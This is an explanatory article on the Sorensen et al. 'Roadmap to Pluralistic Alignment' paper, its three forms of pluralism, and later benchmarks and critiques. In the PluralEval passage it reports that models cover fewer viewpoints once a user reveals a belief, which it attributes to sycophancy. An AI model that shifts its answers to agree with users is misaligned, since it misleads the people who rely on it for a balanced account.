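# "A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment" by Sorensen, Choi and Co-authors (ICML 2024)

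## The paper and its case against averaging human preferences

AI alignment is the attempt to make AI systems act according to human intentions and values. But people's values differ, so a system that suits one person may offend another. Pluralistic alignment, a branch of the field, aims for systems that can represent many values and perspectives instead of one averaged preference. *Position: A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) provides the best-known definitions in the area.

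Sorensen and colleagues posted the paper on the preprint server arXiv in February 2024 and presented it that July at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in Vienna. It is a position paper, arguing for a direction of research, and consists of definitions, recommendations and one small experiment. The twelve authors worked at the University of Washington, Stanford, MIT and the Allen Institute for AI. The first author, Taylor Sorensen, was then a doctoral student at Washington, supervised by the last author, Yejin Choi. The authors ask how, concretely, a system can be pluralistic, and how a benchmark (a standard test for comparing models) could measure it. They use large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, as their test case, but expect the definitions to apply to other AI systems.

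### Where the averaging happens

Developers build a chatbot in two stages. In pretraining, they train a network on a very large body of text to predict the next piece of text. The resulting base model continues a passage roughly as the writers of that text would have, reproducing their disagreements. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant. Developers usually begin with instruction tuning, in which the model learns from sample requests and good answers to them. Many then apply reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They show raters pairs of answers, ask which is better, and train a second model, the reward model, to predict the raters' choices. Then they adjust the language model until its answers score well with the reward model.

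Suppose 60% of raters prefer answer A on a contested question and 40% prefer answer B. The usual reward model represents this split as a difference in scores, r(A) − r(B) = ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41. If the language model gives A with probability q, its expected reward is q·r(A) + (1 − q)·r(B), which is highest when q = 1. A model that only maximizes reward therefore always gives A, and would do so even if the raters had split 51 to 49.

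In practice the effect is milder, because developers usually add a penalty for straying from the model they started with. If that model gave A and B equally often, the odds of A over B after training are 1.5 to the power 1/β, where β is the weight of the penalty. At β = 1 the trained model gives A 60% of the time, which matches the raters. At β = 0.1 it gives A about 98% of the time. Any match would be a coincidence, because developers don't normally choose β to reflect anyone's opinions.

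Sorensen (2025) notes in the dissertation *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models* that direct preference optimization, a later method that trains on the comparisons without a separate reward model, also maximizes averaged preferences. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) points to a commercial cause as well. Companies want products that are consistent and easy to scale, and both goals favor a single coherent pattern of response.

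### Five arguments for pluralism

Sorensen and colleagues offer five arguments against averaging human preferences. Some rest mainly on facts about people and software and others on moral claims, so the two kinds need different tests.

The paper's first argument is that users need customization. A developer may forbid certain outputs, but within those limits a novelist and a customer-service desk want different things, and a developer who knows which values users hold can check how well the system adapts to them. There is little doubt that users want different things. This is a reason to build a system that follows instructions about values, but not to show every user the range of opinion or to reproduce how opinion is divided in a population. The argument also depends on a moral premise, that users are entitled to choose within the limits, and it doesn't specify who sets them.

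Averaging treats the votes of the 40% who didn't choose A as noise around a correct answer, while Sorensen and colleagues regard them as signal. A 60/40 split alone is consistent with either view. If every rater wavers and picks A six times in ten, then everyone mildly favors A, and always saying A is reasonable. But if the raters form two camps with consistent preferences, always saying A fails the smaller camp every time. One can distinguish these cases by checking whether a person's past judgments predict their next ones.

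Sorensen ran such a check for a competition on modeling disagreement. A language model had to predict how individual raters would label new items, given either a long list of the rater's earlier labels or only one. For irony in online exchanges, labeled by 506 raters, the error rate was 28.9% with the long list and 30.5% with the single label. For ratings of whether two questions were paraphrases, the long list reduced the average error from 0.216 to 0.119, though there were only four raters. Some of the variation between raters is therefore predictable, but how much depends heavily on the task. Part of what is predictable may be habit, such as a rater's tendency to choose the ends of a scale. Demographic facts about the raters barely helped, which is a reason not to infer a person's values from their age or nationality. Sorensen and colleagues also suggest that modeling viewpoints separately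 might make it easier to trace a decision to its source.

The paper's strongest argument is about evaluation. People use one general-purpose system for very different tasks, and a single average score hides how well it serves each of them. Wu and Bodhwani (2026) give an example in their survey of the field, *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*. Two groups of equal size answer a yes-or-no question, and 80% of the first group say yes, compared with 20% of the second. A model that predicts 20% for the first group and 80% for the second gets the overall figure of 50% right but is off by 60 percentage points for each group. The argument is arithmetic, with no moral premise beyond the wish to know how a system treats its users. But it applies only to testing, so a developer could run every such test and still release a model that always gives the same answer.

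The remaining two arguments are openly moral. Sorensen and colleagues observe that many modern societies regard the acceptance of competing values as a value in its own right. They cite Tocqueville, Berlin and Rawls on political pluralism, along with philosophers who are pluralists about morality or about truth, and they contrast this tradition with RLHF, which the philosopher John Tasioulas has described as preference-based utilitarianism. But a society may prize pluralism without being right to do so, and the philosophers cited do not all defend the same thing. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) defines monism as the view that a single value, such as happiness, explains the value of everything, and pluralism as the view that several things are good in themselves. Pluralism in this sense is a thesis about values, whereas Rawls starts from the fact that people hold reasonable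 but contrasting beliefs about value, which would remain a fact even if one of those beliefs were true. Iason Gabriel's *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) applies this to AI, arguing that building a system on a single moral doctrine imposes that doctrine on people who reject it. The case against averaging needs only this political point, which even someone who thinks happiness is the only good can accept.

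Lastly, Sorensen and colleagues contend that AI systems should reflect and support human diversity because diversity is desirable in a society. They add two factual claims, that exposure to diverse ideas improves deliberation and that unfairness increases when many decision makers rely on the same algorithm. The second claim is plausible. In hiring, for example, an applicant whom one employer's software wrongly rejects can try elsewhere, unless every employer uses the same software. But a market of many different models, each built around a single perspective, would solve this problem as well as one pluralistic model. Reflecting diversity also needs limits, since human opinion includes racial hatred. Sorensen and colleagues accept this and let developers rule out some perspectives, such as hate speech.

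None of these arguments establishes whose views deserve inclusion. Sorensen and colleagues reply that they do not try to settle exactly to whom or what to align, but they ask developers to be clearer about it and call for the moral discussion to continue. The reply is partly fair, since a definition of a representative sample is useful to a pollster even though it does not specify which country to poll. But each of their definitions of a pluralistic model leaves something unspecified: which answers count as reasonable, which perspectives a user may request, or which population to match. Whoever specifies it makes the moral choice. A company could fully meet the last definition with a model that matches only the views of its own staff.

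### Three forms of pluralism

"A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment" uses the example of whether a government may moderate content on social media. A model with Overton pluralism gives all the reasonable answers together, including the free speech objection and the case for removing terrorist threats. A model with steerable pluralism answers from a particular perspective when a user asks for it, such as a civil libertarian's. A model with distributional pluralism, asked many times, gives each answer as often as a chosen population does.

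For the 40% in the earlier example, answer B appears in every response under one form, when they ask for it under another, and in four responses out of ten under the third. Sorensen and colleagues do not claim that a single model can provide all of this at once, and they expect different forms to suit different uses.

### Uptake

Sorensen's dissertation describes the framework as widely adopted and credits the 2024 paper with coining the term "pluralistic alignment", while acknowledging earlier work on the same problems. The paper may well have been the first to use that exact phrase, but a similar one appeared in *Towards Pluralistic Value Alignment* (2022), by Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues. They objected that most of the literature considered only a single value system, and they combined several by ℓp-regression, which looks for the value system closest to all of them. The number p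 sets how much weight the largest disagreements carry. The result is still a single value system, whereas Sorensen and colleagues want the model's answers to preserve the variety.

A research community has formed under the name "pluralistic alignment." NeurIPS held a *Pluralistic Alignment Workshop* in December 2024, and Mitchell Gordon, one of the paper's twelve authors, was among its organizers. Sorensen and another co-author, Liwei Jiang, helped organize the second workshop, at ICML in Seoul in 2026. Some of the growth therefore comes from the authors' own efforts. Work by others that takes the paper's three forms of pluralism as given is better evidence of its influence. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026), for example, uses them to define pluralistic alignment.

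*Pluralistic Alignment Over Time* (Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith, 2024) proposes adding temporal pluralism, in which a system reflects different stakeholders' values at different times. An assistant that chooses music for a shared office could satisfy the 40% on some days and the 60% on others. Choosing at random in those proportions would have a similar result on average, but Klassen and colleagues also want to track how satisfied each person has been so far. *Being Considerate as a Pathway* (2024) extends the idea to AI agents, which take actions in the world, and proposes that agents pursue their goals in ways that contribute to the group's welfare.

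Wu and Bodhwani give the fullest count of the literature. They collected 70 works available by October 14, 2026, and sorted them by the form of pluralism and by the people whose judgments serve as the standard. Only 29 works specified both clearly enough to enter their table. Some belong in several cells, so the table has 38 assignments in total.

| Form | Population as a whole | Country or region | Subgroup | Total |
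|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overton | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Steerable | 0 | 7 | 9 | 16 |
| Distributional | 3 | 10 | 5 | 18 |

Sorensen suggests in the dissertation that the first row has few entries because Overton pluralism requires new human judgments, whereas researchers can reuse existing data for the steerable and distributional forms. Wu and Bodhwani caution that the counts describe only the works they collected, not the whole field. The 41 works outside the table include studies of personas, roles and neighboring topics, so not all of them are failures. The complaint behind the table is still serious. Studies often conflate what a model should do with disagreement and whose preferences define success, and without an answer to the second question, nobody can tell whether a method has worked.

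### Criticism of the framework

In *Plurality of Value Pluralism and AI Value Alignment* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh takes that question further by separating first-order choices, about which values to use and how to measure them, from second-order choices, about who has the authority to make the first-order choices and by what process. A developer who considers only first-order choices risks "pluralistic value-washing", in which a system shows variety on unimportant matters but remains monist underneath. Kasirzadeh also holds that value pluralism has no single correct implementation, and that converging on pluralism as a universal good would contradict pluralism.

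The point about authority applies directly to "A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment", because Sorensen and colleagues chose to leave that question open. The charge of self-contradiction is weaker, because they propose several definitions of pluralism and grant that some are undesirable in some settings, and because a person can defend tolerance without being neutral about it.

In a talk, *Value Pluralism and AI Value Alignment* (2024), Kasirzadeh complained that many projects of this kind are not grounded in any theory of value pluralism, though psychologists, economists and anthropologists have studied the subject at length. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, a review of 94 alignment papers, supports part of this complaint for the wider field. It reports that most of the papers never define values and use preferences in their place. The roadmap is open to a similar complaint. It cites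 philosophers in its case for pluralism, but its distributional form counts people's answers without recording why they gave them. *Socially Grounded Agentic AI* (2026) makes a related objection, that all three forms lack an account of how values are socially organized and contested. Drawing on the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu, it treats a distribution of opinion as the product of power and position.

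*The Specification Trap* (2025) makes a more radical argument that applies to value alignment in general. If some values are incommensurable, meaning that no common scale ranks them, a system that must pick one action has to weight them anyway, choose arbitrarily or hand the decision back to a human. A chatbot can often avoid the choice by presenting two answers, but a system that moderates social media has to either remove a post or leave it up.

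## Overton pluralism: giving every reasonable answer

In political science, the Overton window is the range of policies that the public considers acceptable at a given time. Sorensen and colleagues extend the term to answers to any kind of question, though they mainly have advice in mind. A chatbot that confidently gives one answer to a moral dilemma, and perhaps a different one the next day, can sway the user's judgment. Laying out the alternatives instead encourages the user to deliberate.

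### The definition

Sorensen and colleagues distinguish between correct and reasonable answers to a query x. An answer is correct if it can be verified conclusively, or if the overwhelming majority of people from various backgrounds would agree with it. An answer is reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if "significant swaths of the population would agree" with it. Developers may add their own restrictions, such as for safety. The Overton window W(x) is the set of all reasonable answers to x, and a model M is Overton pluralistic if M(x) = W(x).

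The paper also states the condition in words, calling a set of answers Overton pluralistic if it "contains" every answer in the window. This is weaker than the equation, which requires the set to equal W(x). If W(x) has four answers and a model gives those four plus an unreasonable fifth, its response meets the verbal condition but not the equation. Sorensen and colleagues clearly want the stricter condition, since they contrast Overton pluralism with presenting an unreasonable answer.

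Sorensen and co-authors suggest measuring success by recall and precision. Recall is the share of the reasonable answers that the response includes, and precision is the share of the response's answers that are reasonable. If a question has four reasonable answers, a response that gives all four plus an unreasonable one has a recall of 100% and a precision of 80%. A response that gives only one reasonable answer has a precision of 100% and a recall of 25%. Both must be 100% for the model's answers, M(x), to equal the set of reasonable answers, W(x).

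### Popular falsehoods and false balance

Suppose 30% of a population believes that vaccines cause autism. The evidence is firmly against the claim, but 30% is surely a significant swath, and under the definition that is enough to put the claim in the window W(x). An Overton-pluralistic model therefore has to include it. A conclusively verified answer that hardly anyone accepts meets neither condition for being reasonable, so the definition, read literally, could exclude it from W(x) while including a popular false one.

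One repair is to use the window only for questions with no correct answer. Sorensen and colleagues introduce the idea with such questions, though their definition doesn't limit it to them. But not every factual question needs a single answer. In *Do LLMs Acknowledge Disputed Facts?*, Fane and Surdeanu collected 1,139 disputed factual claims from the database Wikidata. They note that the legitimate answer can depend on whose sources and authorities one recognizes. None of the four language models they tested reliably acknowledged the disputes, and turning on a model's reasoning mode did more harm than good.

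The vaccine example is a case of false balance, which critics find in journalism when a reporter gives a baseless claim the same standing as a well-supported one. Sorensen and colleagues accept that a badly drawn window could produce it. Part of their answer is the clause about additional restrictions, which would let a developer exclude the vaccine claim, but the developer would then decide which popular beliefs users hear about. Expert annotators could decide instead, though Sorensen and colleagues warn that this may be difficult to scale.

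Sorensen and colleagues also propose that a model state the support or certainty for each answer. For the vaccine claim, stating its support ("three in ten people believe this") is accurate but may make the claim more persuasive, whereas stating the evidence ("large studies have found no link") corrects it. For factual questions, the model should therefore report the evidence. It would in effect give the correct answer and mention the error, as a good encyclopedia does. Sorensen and colleagues noted in 2024 that language models struggled to express certainty well.

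The definition also gives no number for "significant swaths". Sorensen and colleagues suggest finding the window by surveying a population, grouping similar answers, and then polling people on which answers are reasonable, with a minimum level of support for inclusion. A minimum of 5% would produce a very different window from a minimum of 20%.

### OvertonBench

Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, turned the definition into a test called OvertonBench. Sorensen is one of the co-authors. They used 60 questions, 15 on American politics and 45 on subjects such as religion, family and work, and recruited 1,208 people in the United States who matched the census by age, gender and ethnicity and were also politically representative. Each participant did the following for three of the questions:

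1. They wrote a short statement of their own view.
2. They rated answers from eight models, from 1 if an answer did not represent their perspective at all to 5 if it represented it fully.
3. They voted on at least ten statements by other participants, choosing agree, disagree or neutral.

Poole-Dayan and colleagues then used an algorithm to group people who had voted alike, and treated each group as one viewpoint. The groups reflect real differences of opinion, since members approved 85% of the statements from their own group and 49% of those from outside it. A model covers a viewpoint if the group's mean rating of the model's answer is at least 4. The model's coverage of a question is the share of the question's viewpoints that it covers, and its OvertonScore is its average coverage over all the questions.

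One question was whether the government should tighten gun control or protect broad Second Amendment rights, and participants fell into six groups. OpenAI's o4-mini satisfied two of them, the 61% of participants who wanted stricter laws and the 5% with a mixed position, so its coverage was 2/6, or 0.33. Weighting each group by its size raises the score to about 0.66. The other seven models scored zero, which means that even the majority group gave each of their answers an average rating below 4.

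The models averaged 0.39 over all 60 questions, adjusted for question difficulty. DeepSeek V3 was highest at 0.42 and Google's Gemma 3 27B lowest at 0.35, and only Gemma differed significantly from the average. The ranking depended on the subject. DeepSeek V3 was last on the political questions and first on the others, while o4-mini was first on politics and second from last on the rest. When Poole-Dayan and colleagues pooled the models, counting a viewpoint as covered if any of the eight satisfied the group that held it, the score rose to 0.687. On average, then, about 31% of the viewpoints on a question were covered by none of the eight models.

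Part of this shortfall arises because the unweighted score counts every group equally, however small. Each question had only about 60 participants, and the algorithm often split them into many groups. On gay conversion therapy, for instance, o4-mini satisfied five of 13 groups, but those five held 87% of the participants. The other eight groups had about one person each, and one person in 60 is hardly a significant swath. The weighted score largely avoids this problem, but its mean is still low, at 0.48. An answer that satisfied only the largest group on every question would have had a weighted score of 0.524, and only DeepSeek V3 did better.

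The eight models date from early 2025 or shortly before. Poole-Dayan and colleagues also scored three models from later that year on the political questions, using Gemini 2.5 Pro to predict how the participants would have rated them. The results show no sign that newer models are more pluralistic. Grok-4 scored 0.348 and GPT-5.1 0.327, both slightly below o4-mini's 0.362, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.188, the lowest of all eleven models.

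However, the predicted scores are less trustworthy than the human ones. Poole-Dayan and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.88 between the two, but they replaced the human ratings of only one model at a time and kept those of the other seven, which accounts for much of the agreement. Ranking all eight original models by their predicted scores gives a correlation with the human ranking of only about 0.26, mainly because Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranks first by predicted score and seventh by human ratings.

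### Coverage without validity

OvertonScore measures recall but not precision. If o4-mini had added a seventh position on gun control that nobody holds, its score would have stayed the same, as long as the two groups it satisfied remained satisfied. Training a model for coverage alone would therefore encourage it to list as many positions as possible. Models already overestimate how many viewpoints there are, according to *PERSPECTRA* (2026), a benchmark that combines structured debates from the website Kialo with discussions on Reddit.

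Coverage therefore needs a matching measure of validity, the share of positions in a response that belong in the window. OvertonBench lacks the data for this. Its viewpoints come directly from the votes, without a separate poll on which ones are reasonable, so its "window" is the set of views that the participants held. Wu and Bodhwani argue that a benchmark should document who judged a perspective reasonable, because this determines whose window it measures. In OvertonBench the window is American, even for questions that people in other countries wrote.

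### Pluralism and political neutrality

A company worried about accusations of bias may prefer a model that seems neutral, but such a model isn't necessarily pluralistic. Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall had earlier asked people to compare pairs of model responses and judge their political slant. Their study shares seven models and 15 questions with OvertonBench. Across those models, Poole-Dayan and colleagues found a correlation of −0.41 between perceived neutrality and OvertonScore, so models that seemed more neutral tended to cover fewer viewpoints. They suggest that a generic centrist answer can seem neutral while leaving out minority views. This is plausible, but seven models are too few to establish it. If neutrality and coverage were unrelated, a correlation at least this strong in either direction would occur about a third of the time.

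Later evidence suggests that a model can have both. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) defines a neutral response as one that wins as much approval as possible from both sides of an issue while keeping their approval equal. In the study, 7,434 Americans rated responses on 20 divisive issues. Some of the responses came from GPT-5.4, which was instructed to write one short paragraph for each side and a closing sentence that acknowledged reasonable disagreement. The two sides' approval of these balanced responses differed by less than 5% on average. People's approval of them was also less than 10% lower than their approval of responses that argued only for their own side. Including both views can therefore be a good way to seem neutral on an issue with two sides, but it is less clear whether this works for six viewpoints.

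Stray and colleagues also object that OvertonScore always improves as a response includes more perspectives, even though adding one group's view may lower another group's approval and make the response harder to read. This is true of the score's formal definition, but the measured score is less vulnerable because it depends on people's ratings. If an added perspective pulls a group's mean rating below 4, that group no longer counts as represented. For the same reason, merging the best answers of all eight models into one long response might not reach the pooled score of 0.687.

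### Two ways to produce pluralistic answers

Sorensen and colleagues thought RLHF might lead to Overton pluralism by itself if users preferred responses that give every reasonable answer, but noted that people also tend to prefer assertive responses. Two later projects aimed for Overton pluralism directly.

*Modular Pluralism* (2024) describes a system in which a large model works with six small ones. The researchers trained each small model on news or social media from the left, center or right of mostly American politics. Every small model writes a comment on the user's question, and the large model combines the comments into one response. When the question was about taking down the online forum 4chan, one small model added that the forum's users might move somewhere more hidden. Developers can add a community by training one more small model, and they don't need access to the inner workings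 of the large one. The six small models add about 10% to the computation if the large one has 405 billion parameters.

To measure coverage, the researchers used a dataset that pairs everyday situations with relevant values, rights and duties, written by a language model and reviewed by people. Another model checked how many of these each response expressed. Coverage rose from 17% to 29% for the chat version of Llama 2 13B and from 21% to 39% for the chat version of Llama 3 8B. Simply asking the Llama 3 model for diverse perspectives produced 31% coverage. For the smallest Llama 2 model, with 7 billion parameters, coverage fell from 17% to 15%. The method depends on how well the large model summarizes, and across the models tested, only about half of the small models' comments made it into the final response.

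In *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026) trained single small models to give pluralistic answers without being asked to. They started from the same dataset, removed near-duplicates and made sure that each situation had at least five distinct perspectives. They first taught the model to list perspectives and then summarize them for the user. Then, during reinforcement learning, the model wrote several responses to each prompt, and training made those that scored above the group's average more likely. A response could get up to 1.5 points for covering the perspectives in the dataset, 0.3 for avoiding repetition and 0.2 for its format. Each perspective in the response could match only one in the dataset, so that a vague sentence could not get credit for several.

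The points for avoiding repetition were necessary because without them, the model kept lengthening its responses to gain coverage. But like OvertonScore, the reward doesn't penalize a response for adding a distinct perspective that no reasonable person holds.

Fu and colleagues compared their method with *Modular Pluralism* and ordinary prompting on their own test set and on a modified version of OvertonBench. Higher scores are better on both.

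| System | Own test set (0–100) | Modified OvertonBench (0–1) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, prompted for many perspectives | 27.3 | 0.337 |
| Qwen3-8B, after their training | 47.2 | 0.428 |
| *Modular Pluralism*, with Qwen3-14B | 39.2 | 0.389 |
| GPT-5.4, prompted for many perspectives | 39.2 | 0.441 |

The first column gives the trained model an advantage because it was trained on thousands of examples of the same kind. The prompt for the other models also suggested historical, technical and economic viewpoints, although the dataset consists of values, rights and duties. On OvertonBench, whose questions come from elsewhere, GPT-5.4 scores slightly higher. Qwen3-8B's improvement from 0.337 to 0.428 on those questions is better evidence that the training works.

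These scores are not comparable with the average of 0.39 in the original study, because Fu and colleagues used an AI judge and changed its instructions. The original benchmark measures whether people feel that a response as a whole represents them, which, they argue, often favors a response that takes one side. Their judge checks whether the response contains at least one clear perspective that matches the person's view. This is closer to the roadmap's definition, which only requires a reasonable answer to appear in the response. It also removes a safeguard, because a response no longer risks a lower score for annoying people with a long list of perspectives.

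The questions in OvertonBench don't include the user's opinion, but real users often reveal theirs. In *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions*, Mundada, Surana and colleagues (2026) developed PluralEval, a test that breaks responses from real crowd discussions into separate claims and checks how many a model covers. They found that coverage falls systematically once a user reveals a belief, and attribute this to sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with their users. A model might therefore give several positions on gun control to someone who asks neutrally, but fewer to someone who has just argued for a ban. The second user has probably thought less about the opposing views and has more to gain from hearing them.

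## Steerable pluralism and the three kinds of benchmark

Steerable pluralism is meant for requests that call for one particular perspective. For example, a user who has just argued for a gun ban might ask how a committed gun owner would reply. This user wants that perspective presented well, not a list of every reasonable answer.

### The definition

Sorensen and colleagues start from a set A of steering attributes, which can be groups with a shared culture, schools of political or philosophical thought, or single values. A model M takes a query x and an attribute a and produces a response M(x, a). The response faithfully reflects the attribute if it is "consistent with, or follows from" it. M is steerably pluralistic with respect to A if this holds for every attribute in A.

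The quoted phrase sets two standards, and being consistent with an attribute is much weaker than following from it. A bland model could meet the weaker standard by saying that gun policy is complicated, which is consistent with almost any political view but follows from none of them. The stronger standard fits the purpose better, but some attributes don't determine an answer. A strict utilitarian may have only one answer to a dilemma, whereas Catholics disagree among themselves. For groups like Catholics, Sorensen and colleagues suggest that something like an Overton window may be more suitable.

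Steerable pluralism overlaps with personalization, which Wu and Bodhwani define by whether a response suits a particular individual. But the supporter of the gun ban wants a response that reflects someone else's views, and a system that tailored everything to its user would get this wrong. Steerable pluralism also differs from role-play, because a model can mention hunting trips in a convincing drawl and still misstate what gun owners think. Wu and Bodhwani therefore want independent evidence from the people being represented, and they compare how far the model is from that evidence before and after steering.

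Suppose 60% of a group favor a law, and 50% of an unsteered model's answers favor it. When a user asks the model to answer as a member of the group, 95% of its answers favor the law. Steering has moved the answers in the right direction but increased the error from 10 percentage points to 35. Steering should also change the answers little on questions where the group's views hardly differ from everyone else's.

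### Which perspectives to allow

Someone has to decide which attributes belong in A, and Sorensen and colleagues concede that this choice can be as subjective as deciding which answers are reasonable. The problem is somewhat milder for steerable models, because a steering attribute affects only the users who request it, while a view in the Overton window goes to everyone who asks the question. A developer can therefore allow a longer list. Some limits are still necessary, because the person requesting a perspective may be a propagandist who wants to spread it.

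### From group labels to value profiles

Broad labels also encourage stereotyping. If the attribute is "Catholic", a model may present over a billion people as sharing one view. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that evaluators may need to combine attributes, such as religion, age and gender. However, as Wu and Bodhwani point out, each added attribute leaves fewer survey respondents to compare the model with.

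*Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) replaced the label with a written description of one person's values. One language model reads some of a rater's past judgments and writes the profile. A second model, trained for this task, reads the profile and predicts how the same rater judged other items. In one example, the item was choosing not to get a vaccine. The second model gave a 92% probability to "moral" when the profile stressed individual liberty, and 94% to "immoral" when the profile put the collective good first.

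They measured the information in a profile by how much it reduced prediction error on new items, compared with knowing nothing about the rater. For example, if the rater's own examples reduce the error by 0.10 and the profile reduces it by 0.07, the profile has kept 70% of the usable information. In the experiments, profiles kept over 70% on each of four large datasets covering political opinions, hate speech, toxicity and moral judgments. Demographic facts usually added little, except on political opinions, where party leanings were highly predictive and profiles did no better than demographics.

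Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues also sorted raters into groups by profile. For political opinions, two groups kept 51% of the usable information. These groups were largely liberal and conservative, though the method had no access to demographics. For toxicity, two groups kept 60% and differed mainly in their tolerance for offensive language. When raters were split into four groups, demographics were spread almost evenly among them. A group label can therefore stereotype people on one subject even if it describes their views fairly on another.

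This is a good answer to the objection about stereotypes, with some qualifications. In the dataset of moral judgments, each "rater" is a written value, right or duty, so that result isn't about people. The 70% is a share of what the second model could extract from the examples, and much of a person's judgment may be missing from both the examples and the profile. A profile is also a guess, because different values can lead to the same ratings, and people may not want a company to infer their values. Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues suggest letting people write or edit their own profiles.

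### Finding the relevant values

A profile helps only if a model can identify the relevant part. *EVALUESTEER* (Ghate, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested this ability in reward models and in language models used to choose between responses. The study created 288 artificial users by combining 18 sets of values from the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey, with 16 sets of style preferences. Each user's profile contained about 200 statements about values and four about style. The model received the profile and two responses to a question, such as whether family is important, and had to choose the response the user would prefer.

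The best of the six models was right about 75% of the time when given the full profile and over 99% of the time when given only the relevant statements. Guessing would give 50%. The higher figure is partly due to the design, since Ghate and colleagues kept only conversations that GPT-4.1 judged perfectly when given just the relevant statements. But this filter also makes the gap informative, because the relevant statements were always sufficient and the models failed to pick them out from the others.

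Ghate and colleagues also paired responses so that one matched the user's values and the other matched the user's preferred style. When not told which mattered more, all six models favored style, by about 33 percentage points on average. A model might choose a warm, concise answer that contradicts a user's religion over a dry one that respects it. Newer models may well search a long profile better than these, which date from 2024 and 2025. But profile length doesn't explain the bias toward style as easily, since the bias persisted when the profile had only four statements of each kind.

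### Reaching decisions for the right reasons

The perspective that a model should reflect can also be an organization's. In *Whose Alignment?*, Weller and Barkett (2026) estimated how much weight an organization had given to each fact in its past decisions, and how much weight language models gave to each fact when judging the same cases. They compared the two sets of weights by cosine similarity, which is 1 for the same priorities, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones.

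On 1,000 fair-trial cases from the European Court of Human Rights, ten models' scores for how closely their weights matched the court's ranged from −0.21 to 0.84. Models with closer weights predicted the court's rulings better. Describing the court's weights in the prompt helped some of the models whose weights had been far from the court's, and raised GPT-5.4-nano from −0.21 to about 0.70.

On historical German credit decisions, by contrast, five models had similar accuracy, between 44% and 54%, but very different policies. DeepSeek-V3.2 rated 5.5% of applicants as good risks, and GPT-5.4-mini rated 68%. Weller and Barkett correctly conclude that accuracy alone can hide which policy a model follows, but these models are a weak example. All five were close to guessing, since half of the applicants in the test were good risks and approving or rejecting everyone would give 50% accuracy.

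When Weller and Barkett described the lender's weights in the prompt, the models relied more on facts such as the length of the loan. They did not rely more on the applicant's sex and marital status or on whether the applicant was a foreign worker, though the lender had used both. By the roadmap's definition, the models failed to reflect the lender's policy faithfully. But few people would want a model to follow that policy, and anti-discrimination law may forbid it. Safety training may in effect have removed these attributes from A before the lender could choose them, though Weller and Barkett cannot rule out that the models were unable to adopt the policy.

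### Multi-objective benchmarks

Most benchmarks rank models on a single objective. Sorensen and colleagues call these benchmarks monistic and define three pluralistic alternatives, which measure several objectives separately.

The simplest kind is a multi-objective benchmark, which reports every model's score on every objective, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. One model is a Pareto improvement on another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. A model with scores of (0.8, 0.6) is a Pareto improvement on a model with (0.6, 0.6), but not on one with (0.6, 0.8). Models share the top of the leaderboard if no other model is a Pareto improvement on them. With many objectives, this can be nearly every model, since being the best on one objective is enough. A single ranking requires a trade-off function, which combines the scores into one. Sorensen and colleagues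 accept such functions as long as the benchmark also reports the separate scores, so that others can combine them differently.

Several benchmarks of this kind existed before the roadmap. Tsoi and Dönmez (2026) later examined when objectives really conflict. In *Which Objectives Need a Dial?*, they trained small models toward helpfulness and a second objective, varying the weight of each. In data scored by humans, helpfulness and correctness favored different responses in only 3% of response pairs, and training improved both at every weight. Helpfulness and concision favored different responses in 77% of pairs, and no weight improved both. In data scored by GPT-4, however, training never improved both objectives, even when they seemed compatible. Much of this apparent conflict came from long, repetitive responses, which lowered the scores on both objectives, so a benchmark can show a conflict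 between values when the real problem is bad writing.

### Trade-off steerable benchmarks

A multi-objective benchmark treats each model as fixed. A trade-off steerable benchmark also measures whether one model can serve users who weigh the objectives differently. It uses a set F of trade-off functions, and M_f is the model steered toward function f. In the paper's definition (16), a model is steerable to F if f(M_f) ≥ f(M_f′) for all f and f′ in F, so the model steered toward a function must score at least as high on that function as it would if steered toward any other. Sorensen and colleagues suggest scoring a model by the sum of f(M_f) over all f in F.

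Suppose there are two functions:

- f1 = 0.2 × freedom + 0.8 × security
- f2 = 0.8 × freedom + 0.2 × security

The pairs in the table give freedom first and security second.

| Model | Steered to f1 | Steered to f2 | f1 + f2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steerable | (0.4, 0.9) | (0.9, 0.4) | 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6 |
| Fixed, moderate | (0.7, 0.7) | (0.7, 0.7) | 0.7 + 0.7 = 1.4 |
| Fixed, strong | (0.9, 0.9) | (0.9, 0.9) | 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8 |

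The steerable model scores higher than the moderate one but lower than a strong model that ignores steering. The sum therefore mixes ability with steerability. Definition (16) doesn't separate them either. If a model ignores steering, M_f and M_f′ are identical, so the two sides of the inequality are equal and the model counts as steerable.

A user may not mind, since the strong fixed model scores higher on both functions. But testing whether steering works requires a second measure, such as how much the score rises when the model is steered toward the right function instead of the wrong one. The first model scores 0.8 on f1 when steered to f1 and 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.5 when steered to f2, a gain of 0.3. Both fixed models have a gain of zero.

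Sorensen and colleagues knew of no standard benchmark of this type for language models in 2024. In *Steerable Pluralism*, Adams, Hu and colleagues (2025) built two by adapting existing datasets, one on moral questions and one on qualities such as correctness and verbosity. Each target specifies a level for one or more attributes, such as high care and low authority, and the model must choose the response closest to it. Because the targets include low levels as well as high ones, a model can't score well by always choosing the best response overall. Models without steering did about as well as guessing.

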